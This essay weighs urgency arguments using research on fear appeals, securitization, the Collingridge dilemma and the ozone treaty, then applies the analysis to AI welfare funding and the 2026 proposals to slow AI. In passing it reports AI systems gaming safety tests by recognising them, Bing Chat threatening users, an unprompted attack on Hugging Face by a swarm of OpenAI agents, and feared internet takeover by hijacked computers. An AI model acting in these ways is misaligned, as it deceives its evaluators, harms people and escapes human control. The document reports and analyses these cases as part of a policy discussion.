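Counting disasters won't reveal what share of last-chance warnings are true, because the count leaves out disasters that people prevented. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 40 are correct. People act on 30 of the correct ones in time and ignore the other 10. A historian will find 10 disasters and 90 occasions when nothing happened, and may conclude that such warnings are right 10% of the time.

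The millennium bug shows how hard it is to correct for this. In the 1990s engineers warned that many computers, which stored years as two digits, would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong, and many people decided the engineers had exaggerated. But the repairs may have worked, as the treaty to protect the ozone layer did. One way to check is to look at countries that did less. Italy prepared late and also had few problems, which suggests some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, although Italians used a lot of software that had already been fixed by others.

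We also remember a biased sample. AgWeb's *Doomsday Addiction*, a column that mocks fifty years of failed climate predictions, includes Brown's interview. A list of failures can't show how often warnings fail. Campaigners have the opposite list, of engineers and doctors whom nobody listened to until it was too late. A fairer test would collect every such warning from a single year, including the forgotten ones, and decide in advance what would show that the chance had passed.

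MacAskill's comparison of two ways of forecasting is open to the same doubt. Detailed reasoning did well in all the examples he gave: the coronavirus and its vaccine, solar power and AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he wished he had kept score more formally. A formal record would also have included the detailed, confident forecasts that proved wrong, which are much easier to forget.

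## How urgent appeals affect judgement and behaviour

Hardly anyone keeps a record of past warnings, so people judge a new one partly by how urgent it feels. Experiments suggest that a deadline can make something feel urgent without good reason, so the feeling may not reflect how strong the reasons for acting are.

### The mere urgency effect

People often have good reasons to do an urgent task before an important one. The important task may be harder, the urgent one may bring a quicker and more certain reward, or there may be time to do both. Meng Zhu, a marketing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee tested what people do when none of these reasons applies. In the five experiments of *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), they offered people a choice of tasks, and people were more likely to choose the less rewarding one when it seemed about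 to expire.

Suppose a publisher lets a proofreader take one of two chapters. The first pays £20 and the offer expires tonight. The second pays £25 and the offer stands until Friday. Either would take an hour and she has the afternoon free, so the earlier deadline makes no difference to what she can earn. If she takes the first chapter, she earns £5 less and gains nothing in return.

ATD (2018), an association for workplace trainers, compares the "illusion of expiration" in these experiments to advertisements that tell shoppers to buy while supplies last. Zhu attributes the effect to people thinking so much about the time frame that they "lose sight of the outcomes". Consistent with this, the effect weakened when the experimenters drew attention to the rewards as people chose.

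The foundation in the dam example would make the proofreader's mistake if it chose a weak campaign over the clinic because the list was about to close. It can guard against this by asking which it would choose if neither offer had a deadline.

The experiments involved small rewards and deadlines that didn't matter. They show that feeling hurried is poor evidence that a deadline matters, but not that people are wrong to hurry when a planning inspector is about to rule.

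Distant deadlines can mislead people too. *The Mere Deadline Effect* (Zhu et al., 2019) found that people given longer to reach a goal inferred that it was harder, even when the length of time had nothing to do with the difficulty. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that this can make them more likely to procrastinate or give up. People may therefore neglect work that has to start early, such as negotiating a treaty. An advocate who points out how soon the negotiators must start corrects this mistake.

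### Fear and the belief that something can help

Urgent appeals usually describe a threat as well as a deadline. Psychologists call a message meant to frighten people into protecting themselves a *fear appeal*. The best-known account of how these messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

Suppose a council sends out leaflets about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and can cause lung cancer. According to Witte's model, a householder first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial or remote, she throws the leaflet away. If it worries her, she considers whether the recommended remedy works (its *response efficacy*) and whether she could carry it out (her *self-efficacy*).

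If she believes that a fan under the floor would clear the gas and that she can afford one, she tries to control the danger by ordering it. If she thinks that fans are useless or too expensive, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject or decide that the council is scaremongering, though neither makes the gas less dangerous.

These judgements resemble some assumptions behind an urgency argument, but the model concerns her beliefs about the remedy, which may be wrong.

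### Does fear backfire without a remedy?

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that people changed their behaviour most when a strong fear appeal came with a convincing remedy. When the remedy was unconvincing, strong fear appeals produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the message.

Later researchers have disagreed about whether describing a threat without offering a remedy is harmful or just less effective. They usually measure effects by *d*, the difference between two groups' average results in standard deviations.

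Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The average *d* was 0.29, which means that a typical person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to what it recommended than about 61% of the comparison group. The average was 0.43 for messages that assured people that they could act or that acting would work, and 0.21 for messages without this assurance. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The lowest average in their main comparisons was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that raised their self-esteem, such as tanning, but this was too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

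Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were much more selective, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Six studies qualified. A threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threats only after a pilot has shown that their campaign makes people feel able to respond.

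The two results conflict less than they appear to. Someone who reads a frightening message without reassurance may already know what to do, such as how to fasten a seat belt. So the 0.21 does not measure how a threat affects people who feel helpless, the case Peters and colleagues were trying to isolate. Tannenbaum and colleagues also combined behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. On the other hand, six studies are too few to rule out a modest effect, and finding no effect does not show that threats cause harm.

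Individual experiments also disagree. In a smoking experiment, the threatening message had almost no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In an exercise experiment, the threat had its largest effect when the message included no assurance that the women could manage the exercise (1.42), and almost no effect when it included one (−0.11). Each of the exercise comparisons had only 40 women, so chance may explain much of the disagreement.

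Kok and colleagues wrote in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in the laboratory. Both sides agree that frightening messages work better on people who believe they can do something about the threat.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no clear difference between high and moderate levels of fear in the 21 samples that compared them (*d* = −0.05). A campaigner whose warning has failed may therefore gain nothing by making it more alarming. Fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single act, such as a vaccination (*d* = 0.43), than when they asked for repeated effort, such as regular exercise (*d* = 0.21). The two kinds of request were tested in different experiments, so something else about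 those experiments may explain the gap. If the pattern holds more widely, urgent appeals will be better at raising donations than at keeping people in a field for twenty years. That would matter for AI welfare, which needed researchers at least as much as money.

### From alarm to action

Most evidence about fear appeals comes from health research. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society. The average effect size in those 13 was *d* = 0.24, with a likely range of 0.02 to 0.45.

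A much larger experiment on climate change messages has since compared eleven approaches among 59,440 people in 63 countries (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*). One approach, a gloomy account of the consequences of warming, raised people's willingness to share information about climate change by about 12%, more than any other. But none of the approaches made people do more of a tedious on-screen task they could do to have real trees planted, and several made them do less.

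The experiment tested gloomy messages rather than a deadline, so it can't show how people respond to being told they have twelve years left. But it shows why campaigners may overrate alarming messages. It is much easier for them to see how often people share a message than whether anyone does the harder work afterwards.

Research on vaccination has a similar gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in vaccination rates.

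### Problems that persuasion can change

In *The Rhetorical Situation*, the American rhetorician Lloyd Bitzer (1968) defined persuasive speech as a response to an *exigence*, "an imperfection marked by urgency". His definition also requires that people can improve the situation and that speech can help them do it. Death and winter are exigences, but they don't call for persuasion because no speech can change them. A leak that you can stop with a spanner doesn't call for persuasion either, unless you need someone else to stop it.

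The description of a problem therefore matters here, as it does for tractability. For example, a councillor can persuade the town to grit its pavements if she describes the problem as icy pavements rather than as winter, which the town can't prevent.

The speaker also needs an audience, which Bitzer limits to people whom speech can influence and who can bring about the change. By this standard, the audience for the 2008 case against CERN's collider included CERN's council but not most newspaper readers, who could do nothing to stop the collider.

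Often a speaker can't tell beforehand whether speaking will help. Bitzer gives the example of a lawyer whose client has been convicted. She expects the higher court to reject an appeal but isn't certain, so she appeals anyway. Bitzer says that in such cases the decision to speak depends mainly on how urgent the problem is and how likely speech is to help.

This is good advice for the lawyer. Her client faces prison, there is a deadline for appealing, and she can do little else for him, so even a small chance is worth taking. But Bitzer leaves out opportunity cost, which matters much more to a movement deciding where to spend $49 million than to a lawyer who already has the case.

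Bitzer also thought that a critic could check whether an exigence was real, or whether the speaker had invented it or was mistaken, because the facts are open to public inspection. The rhetorician Richard Vatz objected in 1973 that speakers help to create the urgency by choosing which facts to emphasise. Bitzer is right about a flood, which anyone can go and look at. Vatz's objection is stronger where the facts are obscure, as with AI welfare, because an audience that can't inspect the problem has to rely on what speakers choose to tell it.

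### When a claim of emergency succeeds

Political scientists of the Copenhagen School, including Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, study what such speakers can achieve through a process they call *securitization*. A speaker, often a government minister, claims that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and asks for exceptional measures to protect it. In a definition quoted by Stritzel (2007), Buzan and Wæver say that the claim succeeds when a political community comes to share this view of the threat, so a minister's declaration is not enough on its own.

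E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* says that a speaker making this claim usually stresses, and often exaggerates, how serious and urgent the threat is, announces a point of no return, and then offers a possible way out, often a military one. This theory also includes a remedy, then, but the remedy only has to convince the audience. Moltke's war was a way out in this sense, although it proved disastrous for Germany.

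Appeals to a point of no return also affect how people compare alternatives. E-International Relations paraphrases such appeals as "if we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". Anyone who accepts this will see no opportunity cost in acting, because spending on schools and hospitals would be worthless if the country did not survive. The claim is sometimes true, but to justify a particular measure, the speaker also has to show that it makes the country more likely to survive and that a cheaper one wouldn't do as well.

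Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) warns that securitization can lead to excessive responses beyond the control of the law and ordinary politics. Wæver generally preferred to keep problems within ordinary politics, where people can argue about priorities. The danger is greatest when the evidence is weak, because emergency powers make mistakes harder to discover and correct. But ordinary politics can also be too slow for a real emergency, and securitization theory provides no way to tell which emergencies are real. It explains how a community comes to treat something as a threat, whether or not the threat exists.

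### Persuasive and sound

Experiments on fear appeals have the same limitation. Tannenbaum and colleagues included some that warned people about fictitious or little-known diseases. A message counted as successful if people moved towards what it recommended, even if there was nothing to fear.

Fraudsters use the same method. For example, they may email you to say that your bank account will close within 24 hours unless you click on a link. This is a very strong fear appeal because the threat seems serious and personal, the remedy seems certain to work, and you only have to do it once. In fact, the account is not about to close, and clicking on the link is what puts you at risk.

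Honest advocates may be at a disadvantage. If Witte's model is right, Derek made his appeal less moving when he admitted that $50 million a year could not yet be spent well on AI welfare, although he gave his readers a better idea of what their money could do. Advocates who exaggerate how well a remedy works will often attract more support, so donors should judge advocates by their evidence, such as a pilot or a measured effect, rather than by how confident they sound.

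People can also ignore a sound appeal. Radon is invisible and has no smell, and many householders who could test for it cheaply never do.

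## When urgency should guide action before the evidence is in

A householder who wants proof of a radon problem before she pays for a fan can buy an inexpensive test and have her answer in about three months. No such test exists for the dangers of a technology that is still being built. If people who worry about those dangers have to prove that they are real and that their remedy works before anyone will help, the proof may arrive too late to use. This is a serious objection to JWS's demand for evidence of tractability. Most such evidence comes from trying things, so requiring it first would prevent people from gathering it.

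### Easy to change, hard to judge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge described what writers on technology now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell what it will do. By the time they can see its effects, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town council could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law in 1905, but it had no particular reason to. By 1965 it had the accident figures, but half the town lived in suburbs that nobody could reach without a car.

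*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

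Bengio and colleagues found that it had become harder to test AI models reliably before release, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The evidence may therefore get worse while people wait for it to improve. This is more discouraging than Collingridge's view, since he expected people to learn more as a technology spread.

Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that laws, regulators and treaties also take years, if not decades, to set up, and that nobody knows when AI will match human experts. He also wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. That standard is too demanding as a general rule, because two campaigners with opposite fears could both insist on it. But his point about time is a good reason to start work on laws, regulators and treaties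 early.

### Who asks for more evidence

Some people ask for more evidence because they want to delay action. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess the sources. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from an opponent of climate policy in 1990, and one from members of Congress who objected to a Californian AI bill in 2024. All three call for better evidence before anyone acts, and they are hard to tell apart.

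The quiz doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong. People with bad motives can have good arguments. The quiz also uses tobacco and climate change, and the danger was real in both cases. If it had used false alarms instead, the people who asked for more evidence would look wise.

Casper and colleagues make a better argument, which is that AI companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers even advise companies not to write dangers down, in case a legal opponent finds the document. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. If companies don't have to look for harm or report it, the fact that nobody has found much is weak evidence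 of safety.

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish rules about *what* developers may do with AI from rules about *how* they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring nutrition labels is the second. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt rules that produce information, such as requiring companies to register their largest models, report incidents and pay for independent risk assessments. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed fully required such assessments.

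They reply to the objection that these rules may lead to stricter ones by saying that this will happen only if people find the information persuasive. That is fair, but the government will have to employ people to read the information before it can persuade anyone. They are less convincing when they treat such rules as a light burden in general, because letting outsiders inspect a company's secrets may burden the company more than filling in a form.

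They also complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known article calling for "evidence-based AI policy" had business interests that the article did not disclose. Yet the article also recommended a registry and incident reporting, and its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, later joined Casper in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. The two sides disagree mainly about what governments should require while the evidence is still poor.

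### Acting on the wrong picture

People who act early can also waste the opportunity. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense then. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of 2023 could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers much less than one would now.

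His argument covers laboratory research but not politics. Officials could have spent six months in 2023 on the laws and treaties that Bengio says take years. (Amodei was also running one of the companies that would have had to stop.)

Early laws can also rely on definitions that soon become outdated. Lawfare warns that the definitions in many AI bills may not fit future models. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A law that counted only the computing power used in initial training would miss many of these improvements, and legislators would then have to win support for amending it.

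Collingridge wanted people to learn by trial and error, rather than have governments act early and hope for the best. He wanted them to keep technologies flexible and the damage from mistakes small, so that they could change course when they found out more. This is easier with a small commitment than with a large one.

### What a cheap test is worth

The foundation with one grant and a suspect dam can show how much the size of the commitment matters. As before, there is a 10% chance that the fault is real, a million years of healthy life are at stake, and the clinic would provide 100 years. But suppose the foundation now doubts that its campaign can work at all. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the campaign would raise the city's chances by five percentage points (*a* = 0.05) and a 99% chance that it would achieve nothing. Funding the campaign is then worth:

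> 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 50

The clinic is worth twice that, so the foundation should refuse the campaign.

A lawyer offers to find out whether the minister has the power to add a dam to the repair list. The campaign will work if he does and fail otherwise. Her fee would buy 5 years of healthy life at the clinic. There is a 99% chance she will find that he lacks the power, and the foundation will fund the clinic as it would have done anyway. There is a 1% chance she will find that he has it, and the foundation will switch to a campaign worth 5,000 years of healthy life, a gain of 4,900. The expected gain is 49 years, or 44 after her fee.

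If there is a chance *w* that the list closes before she reports, the gain is:

> 49 × (1 − *w*) − 5

This stays above zero until *w* reaches about 0.9. Beyond that point the foundation should save the fee and fund the clinic.

So the foundation can agree with JWS about the grant and with Derek about the lawyer. But if the campaign had a one in a thousand chance of working instead of one in a hundred, the average gain would be 4.9, slightly less than the fee, and the test wouldn't be worth paying for. A donor who accepts this reasoning therefore doesn't have to pay to test every idea that might conceivably work.

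The test must also be able to produce a disappointing result. Suppose the lawyer recognises a workable campaign 80% of the time but also approves some useless ones. If she approves 10% of the useless ones, hiring her still gains about 24. If she approves more than about 35% of them, she isn't worth her fee. Amodei similarly wrote, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that the search for evidence of danger from AI should be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

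With slightly better odds, insisting on the test can be a mistake. If the campaign has a 5% chance of working, funding it at once is worth 250. Hiring the lawyer first is worth 340 if the list is certain to stay open, but only 95 if it is certain to close. The two options are equal when *w*, the chance that the list closes, is about 0.37. Above that, the foundation should fund the campaign without waiting for the lawyer, even though the campaign will probably achieve nothing. Demanding proof does real damage only when the list is fairly likely to close and the campaign already looks better than the clinic on average.

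### Six conditions

An urgency argument can justify a large commitment if it meets six conditions. A small commitment that people can easily undo needs less.

| Condition | What a large commitment needs | What a cheap test needs |
|---|---|---|
| A credible threat | A mechanism, and a probability that has survived criticism | A mechanism that nobody has good reason to dismiss |
| A closing mechanism | What will close the chance, and roughly when | Nothing, if the answer is worth having anyway |
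| An available act | Someone able to do it, and some evidence that it works | Someone able to find out whether it works |
| No adequate later substitute | A reason why later people could not do the job as well | Only that the answer arrives in time to use |
| A better return than the displaced use | A comparison with the best alternative | A price that is low for what the answer might change |
| Limited or reversible harm if wrong | Safeguards, or a way back | The same |

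A large commitment that would beat the alternatives even with no deadline doesn't need a closing mechanism.

The third condition applies to scientific warnings too. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper about early warnings of sudden changes in the climate, cites research showing that even a skilful warning needs somebody who can act on it.

The condition about harm should apply just as strictly to cheap projects. A laboratory can make a dangerous virus on a small budget, and a campaigner can turn a minister against a cause in one bad meeting. Small projects also tend to grow because the people they employ want them to continue, so they need a stopping rule as much as the reading scheme did.

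### The ozone treaty

Governments have sometimes been right to make a large commitment before the science was settled. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet found any ozone missing. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who say that this kind of prediction led people to check for damage. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

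When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers were flying aircraft into the hole that month to find out. Two weeks after the signing, they announced their first results, which pointed to chlorine.

The treaty nevertheless met the conditions well. Chemists had tested the reactions in laboratories, so the threat was credible whatever had happened over Antarctica. CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years and nobody could remove them, so each year of delay reduced what a ban could protect, although there was no fixed deadline. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which showed that governments could enforce such a rule and that people would still buy deodorant made without CFCs. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers would be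 worth far more than replacing CFCs would cost. If the science had turned out to be wrong, factories could have gone back to making CFCs.

The main weakness in the case for acting in 1987 was that some uses had no good substitutes. Manufacturers had cut back their research in the early 1980s, when they stopped expecting regulation, and had little reason to resume it until regulation looked likely again. In this case, acting helped make the problem tractable, because if governments had waited for substitutes before regulating, manufacturers might never have developed them.

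Governments also limited what they committed to. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to review the science at least every four years. In 1990, with better evidence, they agreed to stop using them altogether, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. The ozone layer is now recovering slowly. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those too.

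### AI welfare at two sizes

In July 2024, the threat to AI welfare was less certain, and nobody had tested a remedy. Suppose somebody had asked for a team of ten at $2 million a year. That is about 4% of the $49 million in the 5% motion, which is close to the lawyer's fee of 5% of the clinic's value. Experts had not ruled out the threat, and researchers were available to look for ways to measure what an AI system prefers. The team would not have needed to settle beforehand whether the work could be left to others later, because its results would help to decide that. It could have done harm by lending its authority to a bad method, but publishing its doubts along with its findings could have limited that harm.

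This does not prove that the team would have been worth $2 million, which would have saved 400 children at JWS's price for bednets. It would have been worth that much only if the answer had a fair chance of changing how people spent much larger sums or how companies designed their systems. Both changes were plausible by 2024, but a donor should have asked to see the plan.

The 5% motion fails three of the conditions, because its supporters had no evidence that work on that scale would help, had not compared it with what it would displace, and had no safeguard against doing harm. The gradual version one commenter outlined would have avoided most of these problems.

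### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In 2026, people asked for much more on behalf of AI safety. In June, Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* said the proposal lacked specifics and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argued that the company was right to issue a warning but had understated how hard the technology would be to control.

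Amodei's essay in September was more specific. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet by hijacking computers on a huge scale. He proposed three steps:

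1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and work out how to check that everyone complies.

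He did not want to stop development, but he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI systems behave as people intend.

Slowing down is an unusual response to a closing window because it keeps the window open for longer. In the original dam example, lowering the list's chance of closing from 0.5 to 0.3 would make waiting worth 380 more. But if the foundation had no useful campaign to run next year, the extra time would be worth nothing. Amodei also asks what people would do with the time gained by a pause, and answers that researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

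His argument meets the first two conditions better than the case for AI welfare does. He points to a real incident, describes a mechanism and gives a rough date, so people will be able to check his forecast by September 2027. Seven months before his essay, Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI systems could not yet escape everyone's control. The attack on Hugging Face did not refute them, but it showed how soon such a judgement needs checking. It is harder to tell whether each of his steps would work.

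Anthropic took the first step itself. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can require limited redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that METR can publicly challenge the redactions but can't see customer data or the design of the models. It also reports worries that evaluators may not be independent, because the companies choose them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but says that evaluators are not getting the full access it promised.

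Even so, this step is close to an easy test. It demands little compared with a slowdown, a company can change the terms if they don't work, and it produces evidence that outsiders could not otherwise get. That evidence is more useful if evaluators can publish bad news. METR apparently can, but Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators need permission to publish, so if they publish nothing, outsiders can't tell whether they found any problems.

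The second step has made less progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that AI companies needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Later in September, six technology companies signed a White House safety accord, but it is voluntary.

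On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains, it would let regulators block dangerous models and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Models above certain capability levels would need matching safety improvements, but Amodei did not say what the levels should be. That could be a serious gap, since people are likely to cooperate less when they are unsure where a dangerous threshold lies, according to evidence cited in *From trends to optimized forecasts*.

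Anthropic also adopted some measures, which Amodei described as experiments, without waiting for a law. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on improving later ones. The six weeks are about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the danger, and the 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require. One company's delay doesn't slow its rivals unless they copy it.

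Progress on the third step depends on governments that had been unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds. That would require the kind of agreement the United States sought with its 1946 atomic plan but never got.

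Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 and revised this to 85 after the second, while he himself wants the car to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate us from disaster, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

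The car comparison is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown makes us safe, but it leaves out other drivers. One driver's stopping protects the others only if they stop too. Amodei gives this as a reason to reject a pause, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. thezvi replies that the United States has a large enough lead to manage that risk, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that everyone joined. That is a fair question, because the answer affects what governments should try to negotiate.

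According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further than a slowdown by permanently outlawing "superintelligent" AI. A permanent ban needs a stronger case than a waiting period, because people would give up the benefits for as long as it lasted. The father of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long delay to medical research would mean that other families lose people in the same way. One argument for the ban is that legislators could repeal it later but couldn't undo a catastrophe. Whether that justifies the ban depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether a ban in one country would prevent it.

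Anthropic also has commercial reasons to look responsible, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. That is a reason to check how it uses the six weeks, and METR's staff are in a position to do so. If they publish what they find, legislators will have some evidence of what a short delay can achieve before deciding whether to require longer ones.
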